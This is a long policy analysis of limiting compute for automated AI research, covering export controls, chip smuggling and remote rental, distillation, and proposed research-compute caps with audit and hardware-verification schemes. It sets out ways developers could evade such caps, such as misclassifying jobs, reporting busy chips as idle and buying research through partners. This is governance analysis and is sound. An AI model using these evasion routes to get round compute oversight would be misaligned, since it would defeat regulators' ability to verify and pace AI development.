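The 96 sites in the database can draw up to 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The Abilene site alone now has more computing power than OpenAI used for all its R&D at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements, satellite images and building permits. It estimates their power from evidence such as the cooling equipment on the roofs, since nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. TechSpot reports that it also uses permits for gas turbines. Epoch AI then estimates the compute inside by dividing the power by the amount each chip uses, based on the type of chip probably installed.

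Data center construction also gives regulators warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites it covers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A government could therefore refuse a permit or a grid connection long before the chips arrived. This would limit future capacity but not research at existing sites, and companies might put the chips in other buildings.

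Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its database of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. This is impressive for a nonprofit that cannot demand records. The method also works in countries that have not offered to help, and Epoch AI has used it to study a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A government could find much of the remaining 56% from electricity bills, customs records and mandatory reports, though these would work less well against an owner determined to hide a data center.

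Hiding a given amount of compute is also getting easier, because it takes less power. Servers with H100 chips used about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, not counting cooling, while Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A cluster at the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, about 100,000 H100s, would have needed 128 megawatts with the older servers and would need 85 at the newer site. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. If the difference comes from more efficient chips and continues, the power needed for the same compute will fall by about 30% a year, and the cluster will need about 29 megawatts in three years.

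### Spreading the work over several sites

A developer can also divide a cluster among several buildings, but Sastry and colleagues note that developers usually keep the chips together because communication over long distances makes training less efficient. In ordinary training, many chips process different pieces of text and then combine their results before the next step. Short, very fast connections inside a single data center make this practical.

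The more often distant sites communicate, the more the connection between them slows training. Suppose two sites train copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each. One copy is 200 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange their results after every step, training takes more than twice as long. If they exchange results after every 100 steps, the delay adds less than 2%. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more compute to get an equally good model.

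Automated research is easier to spread across sites than a single large training run. An AI agent needs only enough chips to hold its model, and small experiments do not have to communicate with one another while they run. A laboratory could run different experiments at different sites and exchange only code and results between them. Near-frontier experiments are an exception because they need many chips working together. If they determine the pace of progress, spreading the chips out would slow research much more.

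If a laboratory divided 100,000 H100-equivalents among 50 sites, each site would hold 2,000 and draw about 1.7 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2. That is roughly 1% of the average draw of the sites that Epoch AI tracks. Satellite images probably could not distinguish such a site from an ordinary commercial building.

The laboratory would still have to get 100,000 chips, and few companies sell them. Sastry and colleagues consider an international registry of AI chips, which could reveal a large buyer even if it spread its purchases widely. It would be easiest to start the registry with new chips, but it would also need to cover the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The five largest owners could report 71% of those. Regulators would have to trace the other 5.8 million through many smaller companies, and that is almost as much compute as all five frontier developers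 were using at the time.

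## What have export controls on chips shown?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. No other policy comes as close to testing whether restricting compute can limit AI development. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy to restrict China's supply of compute while American industry builds as much as it can.

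Export controls are an imperfect test of limits on automated AI research, because they restrict a country rather than an activity. A Chinese company can devote every chip it obtains to research, and American developers face no limit. Chinese companies can also learn from American ones that are ahead of them, which they could not do if a limit held everyone back equally. People also did most of the research during these four years, so the results are better evidence about human researchers with too few chips than about AI researchers that run on chips.

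### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022, requiring licenses to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule identified the chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links and sold it to China legally. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted the H800 as well. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with American technology.

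In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS expanded the controls with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some trained models. The Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026, BIS loosened the rules for China (Federal Register, 2026). It had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but now it would review each application on its merits. The exporter had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, that the buyer would keep unauthorized users out, and that an independent American laboratory would test the chips. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to customers in the United States, so the limit rises with American purchases.

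Chinese developers could also avoid importing chips by renting them abroad. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that exporters needed a license to supply a Chinese company's data center in any country, but Chinese developers could still rent chips that somebody else owned. BIS addressed this on November 15 with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

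Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule regulates the chips instead of the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. A data center that later starts renting to such companies also needs a license. The rule adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies.

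Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 (1,000 × 16), so the threshold is about 750 H100s. With that many chips, the final training run of 170 million chip-hours in the earlier example would take 26 years. The experiments for multi-token prediction, which would take almost four years on eight H100s, would take about two weeks. The threshold counts all of a data center's Chinese customers together and combines sites that work as one. Even so, it restricts frontier training far more than experiments.

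The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. Its effect on Chinese research will not be visible until 2027.

### How chips got through

The best-documented enforcement case is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that in 2024 he learned the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

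The government took another 17 months to act. On November 23, 2026, it put Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any occurred. Megaspeed says it conducted lawful business, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

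Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's best chips into China. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was as concerned about renting as about smuggling, and cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

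American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives a general reason for such failures: officials cannot track AI chips at scale, and buyers can work through subsidiaries and intermediaries. A limit on automated research would face the same difficulty with developers that tried to evade it, but it would be easier to enforce against the largest American developers, whose data centers are already known.

### The gap in compute

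China's own chip industry is far behind. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a research group, told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still performs worse than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

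Feith and Anthropic both want tighter controls, but shipment data support their account. Huawei supplied about 3% of the AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 and Nvidia supplied 65.5%, which puts Huawei at just under 5% of Nvidia's total. That figure could fall to the forecast 2% even if Huawei made more chips. For example, it would halve if Huawei's output doubled while Nvidia's quadrupled.

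*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares two policies. Under the looser one, the US government makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, it stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the licenses for the H200. The table shows how many times larger the US stock of compute would be than all the compute available to Chinese firms.

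| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American stock of compute is the same under both policies, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40% less compute in 2027. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, five American companies owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity that the Chinese companies rented abroad. Rhodium's estimate of the current gap, about six times, includes both. The two estimates differ in date and method, but together they suggest that Chinese developers get something like half of their compute from smuggling and foreign rentals that strict enforcement would stop, which is similar to the projected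 40% loss.

By 2030 Chinese production matters as much as American policy. Strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth leads to the same fivefold gap as the looser policy with slow growth. So if strict enforcement caused the faster growth, as opponents of the controls predict, the United States would gain nothing by 2030 in exchange for its lost sales. It would still have had a larger lead in the years before, which could be decisive if automated research accelerates soon. Rhodium expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will probably keep the government from committing fully to either policy.

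### A much smaller gap in capability

American developers' lead in models is much smaller than their lead in chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, and the lag was slightly longer than in October 2025. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so this lag is a reasonable proxy for China's lag behind the United States. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but far behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

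Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with about a tenth of the frontier's compute stay so close to it. In the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues use, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. A tenfold deficit should therefore leave a developer about 15 points behind, whereas a gap of 8 points corresponds to only a 3.4-fold deficit. By this rough estimate, developers with less compute seem to make up a factor of about three in other ways.

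That factor could be too high. The tenfold deficit is in total spending, and the difference in the size of final training runs may be smaller. Epoch AI warns that models trained to imitate others may do better on benchmarks than in general use. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any lead American companies have in models they keep private.

### How developers with less compute keep up

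The first explanation is leakage, meaning the controls never reduced Chinese compute as much as intended. Leakage helps explain why the national gap is sixfold or sevenfold rather than fourteenfold. It explains less about a company such as Z.ai (Zhipu AI), whose disclosed spending already includes payments to outside compute providers. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

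Copying methods also helps followers catch up. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But Epoch AI points out that copying closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and leading developers also read Chinese papers and study Chinese models. A follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and perhaps another three months to train a model, so a lag of four months is about what one would expect from a very fast copier.

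A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington research group, describes Chinese use of this technique as a campaign to extract American AI capabilities. About 4 billion tokens, a surprisingly small amount of text, are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

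Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. That reduction would be enough to explain the missing factor of three, so distillation is the most convincing explanation. However, the evidence for the size of its effect comes from only a few models and benchmarks.

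The last explanation is that scarcity makes researchers more efficient. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says the success of DeepSeek-R1 encouraged this view. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model, perhaps a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. DeepSeek's engineers had developed several new ways to save compute. Barnett credits the company with 5 of the 17 innovations cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 builds on, but cautions that developers tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates that share.

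DeepSeek had plenty of compute by the standards of a small laboratory. Running the experiments for multi-head latent attention, one of its best-known inventions, on eight H100 chips would take a year and a half. Most of the biggest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had far more compute than DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore doubts that developers with less compute innovate faster.

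Chinese developers' behavior suggests the shortage is real, since companies with enough chips would have little reason to smuggle them or rent them through intermediaries abroad. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Zhipu needs investors and chips, so it has some reason to stress the difficulty, though claiming to have caught up could help it sell its models.

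Copying and distillation, the methods that let Chinese developers keep up, depend on another developer having more compute. If a limit applied to every developer, nobody would have a much better model to learn from, so these methods would save less compute. The small capability gap is therefore weak evidence that a worldwide limit on research compute would fail. It is stronger evidence against a limit that leaves some developers free to publish methods and sell access to their models.

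### The dispute over tighter controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive connects export controls directly to automated research (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress too much for safety work to keep pace. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He also asks Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. As Rhodium reconstructs his reasoning, the United States can slow down only if China does too.

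China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei asks for restrictions meant to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

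Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but that does not make its argument wrong. Xiang's objection is harder to answer. Export controls might give Beijing a reason to accept a joint limit, because China would be negotiating from a weaker position. But they also make it easy for Chinese officials to treat any proposed limit as another attempt to hold the country back, and they push China to build a chip supply that no foreign government could cut off.

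Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China preserves American influence better than banning sales. In testimony reported by IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026), he said that American companies should get each new generation of chips first and sell the older ones around the world. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95% to almost nothing in three or four years. Huang thinks a total ban would speed up China's own chip industry, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Nvidia has a financial incentive to argue this, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. But the company said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, in the 11 days between Huang's resignation and return.

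American policy only partly explains the fall in Nvidia's share. Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to give up American chips to build up its own suppliers. That weakens both sides of the argument, because China might pursue self-reliance whether or not the United States sells to it.

Whether a chip is old or new also matters less for research than for commerce. Even the older H200 outperforms Huawei's latest chip. A developer running many small experiments can use older chips almost as well as new ones, though they need more power and space. Selling China only older chips would thus protect an American lead in serving models cheaply at scale more than it would restrict Chinese research.

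### Effects on algorithmic research

Barnett infers from the catalog of 36 innovations that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware. Chinese companies, for example, owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Even if the median innovation needs 1,000 H100s by 2028, as Barnett projects, that would be enough to work on a thousand such innovations at once.

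However, this inference is based only on a comparison of China's hardware with the experiments in published papers, not on a measurement of whether Chinese research slowed. Chinese companies also need their chips to train models and serve customers. A country can have enough hardware for any single experiment and still make slower progress because it can run fewer experiments.

A compute shortage would slow research more if the research were automated. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, Chinese companies would have 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 under the looser policy as under strict enforcement. Assuming they use the same share of it for research under both policies, the formulas applied earlier to a fivefold cut imply that strict enforcement would slow research by people by a factor of about 1.7, and fully automated research by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4.

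Epoch AI adds that frontier companies can run better AI researchers, and more copies of them, than their rivals can, so the capability gap could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same. Distillation might not close that gap, because a company can use its best model for research without selling access to it.

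## What rule on compute would bind automated research, and could it be checked?

The chips in an automated laboratory run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the next model. If a rule limits only one of these uses, the laboratory can move its chips to the others. The oldest compute rules have this weakness because they apply to individual training runs. Newer proposals would limit how much of a developer's total compute may go to research.

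### Thresholds on single training runs

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, examines such thresholds. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Neither rule prohibited training a larger model.

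Such a threshold barely affects research. In the earlier example of one idea's path through a laboratory, the confirming run takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory could do more than 800 of these runs before their total reached 10^25 FLOP, and even then it wouldn't cross the threshold, which applies to each model separately. All the experiments behind multi-token prediction, one of the innovations in Barnett's catalog, took less than 4% of 10^25 FLOP. Writing code and reading results don't count as training, so a laboratory could run any number of agents on this work without crossing the threshold.

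A stricter law could forbid large training runs. But the earlier comparison of compute cuts showed that this could speed up the search for better algorithms, because it frees chips for experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". Developers would accumulate improvements they had not yet used in a large model, and progress could jump as soon as someone approved the next large run. Until then, a rival could steal the improvements.

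### Caps on total operations or hardware

A cap on all of a developer's compute would close this gap, because agents, experiments and training would share one allowance. The law could limit either the operations a developer performs in a year or the hardware it holds. Hardware is easier to check, because the number of operations depends on how busy the chips are, which is hard to tell without the operator's records. But a hardware cap would not stop a developer from doubling its research by keeping the same chips busy twice as much of the time.

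The larger problem is that the developer decides what to give up. As in the earlier example of a fivefold cut, it could protect its research by taking chips away from customers, so a rule aimed at research would reduce service to users instead.

### Limits on the share used for research

Proposals for direct limits on research multiplied after July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, best known for the AI 2027 scenario, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested how a domestic rule might work.

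Its main compute proposal would require a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for research that makes models more capable. In an emergency, the government could raise the customer minimum to 100%, which would amount to a pause. Even then, companies could stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and their human engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute.

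The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. Regulators would raise the minimum to 25% once it seemed to be advancing safety more than capability. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler rule for the same organization. A developer could use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research and would choose how much of the rest to spend on serving customers, spend on safety work or leave idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

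### What the one-year estimate assumes

The AI Futures Project forecasts the effects of such rules with its AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development. Like Whitfill and Wu's model, it combines research labor with experiments and assumes that improvements get harder to find over time. Capability depends on software quality and training compute, so cutting research compute slows progress in two ways. Better software arrives later, and the developer has less compute to train models with it. Once AI does most of the research, experiments are the main bottleneck. The estimate of how much they limit progress is based partly on a poll of AI researchers, which is thin evidence.

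For the August minimums, the group assumed that the rule would begin when AI had fully automated software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that date ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group also assumed that the published safety research would raise capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities research. The developer would then have the equivalent of 10% of its compute for capabilities research, although the rule nominally allows 5%.

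A much simpler calculation gives a similar delay for the November cap. In Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company, 66% of compute contributes to capabilities. Reducing that to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. If the company's total compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the time it needs to regain its original research compute is:

delay ≈ ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 1.2 years

That is about 15 months, or about 19 months at Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. A company that used half of its compute for research before the cap, as OpenAI did in 2025, would fall only about 12 months behind at the faster growth rate.

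This calculation treats compute as the only limit on progress and assumes companies would keep buying chips at the same rate. They might buy fewer if they could use only 15% of them for research, which would lengthen the delay. The calculation also assumes that the other 85% contributes nothing to capabilities, so any evasion would shorten the delay.

The effect of a percentage cap on research compute depends heavily on how fast total compute grows. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, a 4.4-fold cut would slow fully automated research by a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, according to the formulas applied earlier. The AI Futures Project uses 1.5 years as an example of the time between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. With that slowdown, it would take 3.6 to 6.6 years. If total compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, regulators would have to lower the 15% cap to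 4.5% after one year and 1.4% after two to keep research compute fixed.

### A limit that waits for a trigger

The AI Futures Project itself notes that a constant share gains most of its time at relatively low capability levels, when delay is less useful than it would be later. The group would prefer a limit on risk, if anyone could measure risk well enough. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a company might have to stay below 1% a month. Even this strict limit would allow a lot of danger, because three companies at 1% a month would together reach about a 40% chance of catastrophe within 17 months.

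The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional limit on research. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, safety research, or defenses against AI-enabled attacks. IFP does not argue that automation has made this necessary yet, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write the guidelines in advance.

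A conditional rule imposes little burden if automated research turns out to be slow or harmless, so people who disagree about the future could still agree on the trigger. Its weakness is that it may take effect too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time officials agree that AI has automated coding, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Leicht (2026) similarly warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly oversight reports in 2027.

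A trigger also doesn't remove the need to monitor compute. Lifland argues that a company could get around almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody checks. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor, which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger favors. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally use both. Leicht thinks input limits look fairly easy to game and would combine them with safety standards and direct limits on the speed of progress.

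### From a job log to a public disclosure

To enforce a 15% cap, an auditor has to know what the chips were used for. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a four-step procedure on the proposal's website, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

1. The company logs every job with its user, type of chip, time and chip-hours. For a research job, it also records the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. An auditor who finds an agent doing capabilities research can then trace all its experiments.
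2. The company converts chip-hours to a common unit and classifies the jobs, using both AI and people. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Converting between chips requires judgment. An H200 is no faster than an H100 at arithmetic, but its faster memory can make it worth more for running a language model. A company could understate its research compute by choosing a low conversion ratio for the chips its researchers use, so Dean and Larsen would require it to publish the ratios.

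The table applies their example disclosure to a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, which has 336 million chip-hours available in two weeks. The percentages, including the 64% for capabilities research, are illustrative and do not describe a real company.

| Use | Share | H100-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 215 million |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 7 million |
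| Other customer traffic | 19% | 64 million |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 13 million |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 13 million |
| Idle | 7% | 24 million |

The first two rows count toward the cap and add up to 66%, or 222 million chip-hours. A 15% cap allows 50 million, so the developer would have to move about 171 million chip-hours to other uses or leave those chips idle. The 50 million would still be enough to code and test about 3,000 ideas like the earlier example every two weeks, if nothing else used them.

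The auditor can first check that the logged hours add up to the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period. This makes it harder to leave a job out of the log, but a company could still report busy chips as idle. In the example, the idle 7% is 70,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what the cap allows for research. Power readings would help detect false reports, because a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

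Each disclosure would also describe some of the projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest picking perhaps 30 at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If the company misclassified a tenth of the compute in this category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects would be misclassified is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). If it misclassified only 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one disclosure, but close to 100% over a year of disclosures. This works only if the descriptions are honest and a reader can recognise capabilities research from them.

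Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure would withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. The delay in the simple calculation above would then shrink from 15 months to between 11 and 12.

The penalties for false reports matter as much as the method. Dean and Larsen would have frontier developers report the figures first in the safety frameworks they must publish under SB 53, a California law, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability. A chief executive who could face legal consequences has a reason to check the figures internally before reporting them. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, but it opposes a legal requirement to do so. Voluntary reports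 may be enough to inform the public, but a cap could hardly rely on them, because companies could choose not to report.

Outside auditors have already begun similar work. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would monitor figures such as the division of compute, verify safety practices and report incidents. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce its minimums if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer to have auditors inside the companies as well.

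### Work that is hard to classify

Safety research often makes models more capable. For example, a training method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This would close a loophole, but some useful safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same 15%.

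The August proposal would discourage companies from using safety compute for capabilities research by requiring them to publish what they do with it. A company that did capabilities research with this compute would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. But researchers might then avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models and code, because publishing the work could reveal trade secrets. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that shows a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Another option is for auditors to estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its frontier models.

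In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition will be exact, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would remove the incentive to move compute toward safety research and serving customers. They also treat work that takes little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for pre-training, which relies on large experiments, but risky for post-training, where an important experiment may use very little compute, as in Anthropic's safety work on Claude Opus 4.8.

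Customer traffic raises a different problem, because even the company may not know at the time whether it will later train on it. A conversation could count as customer service in one disclosure and become training data three months later, after the company has published its totals. An auditor would then have to trace the data back and correct the earlier figures. The August proposal avoids this by forbidding companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Without the ban on buying data, a developer could sell access to a partner, let the partner generate millions of solved problems, and buy the best ones.

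A developer could also do research through an ordinary customer account. If an employee or contractor uses the public service to design experiments, the log may list them as just another paying customer. Two developers could also do this for each other. If each used 10% of the other's compute for its own AI researchers, both could report using 15% for research while actually using 25%. To prevent this, a rule would have to count research compute toward the limit of the company that benefits, wherever the chips are. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in each disclosure that they are not using outside compute this way.

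Privacy makes such research harder to find. AI companies promise some customers not to keep their conversations, and the proposed log would not contain transcripts. The auditor would see the account, the model and the number of tokens, but could not tell whether the customer was planning a sales campaign or a new training method.

### Checks built into hardware

A domestic cap may not need new technology. IFP and the AI Futures Project both think legal penalties could make one enforceable, and the AI Futures Project would rely on auditors inside the companies. An agreement between the United States and China is harder to enforce, because neither government would simply trust auditors chosen by the other. Engineers have proposed several technical checks that reveal how a data center uses its chips without exposing models or customer data.

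| Check | How it would work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip isolates a program and issues a signed record identifying it | Nvidia offers a version; stronger ones need development |
| Data center metering | Sensors record power use or similar signals to infer the type of work | Immature |
| Spot checks | An independent system repeats a small sample of jobs and compares the results | Immature |
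| AI inspectors | An AI system reads private records, reports only whether the company complied, and then has its memory wiped | Immature |
| Inference-only retrofit | Changes to a data center let it run models but not train them | Proposal |

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of verification, and that most of the promising ideas have no working prototype yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not a specialist, also concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready. Today, a treaty to stop training would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let governments turn the data centers back on for permitted work.

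Even mature versions of these checks would have trouble enforcing a limit on research, because they mostly identify the kind of computation, not its purpose. In an inference-only data center, for example, engineers could restrict the connections between servers enough to make large training runs impractical while still letting the servers answer customers. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example meant sending 200 gigabytes between sites at every exchange, while an agent's 10,000-token answer takes up about 40 kilobytes. But research agents could run in that data center too, since a chip runs them the same way it runs a customer's agent. The restriction would also do little to stop an experiment that fits on one server.

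Signed records could show which model ran and with what software, but someone would still have to judge the content of the work. An AI inspector might do this if both sides trusted it and could be sure it leaked nothing. Each side would also need confidence that the other had no hidden data centers, which no device inside a declared data center can provide.

IFP wants the government and AI companies to test such tools against people trying to defeat them. In its proposed contest, each team would receive a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, perhaps several hundred H100s, and would agree to mock limits on its use. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken it. IFP also proposes a full pilot data center, because a tool that works on a small cluster may be too expensive or too easy to evade at full scale.

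### Costs and side effects

A cap on research would at first give ordinary users more access to AI. In Larsen and Dean's example of a restricted company, the share of compute contributing to capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Companies could use the extra compute to cut prices or loosen usage limits, though some chips might sit idle if demand did not grow fast enough. Later, users would be worse off because better models would arrive more slowly. IFP stresses that this could delay economic growth and new treatments for disease.

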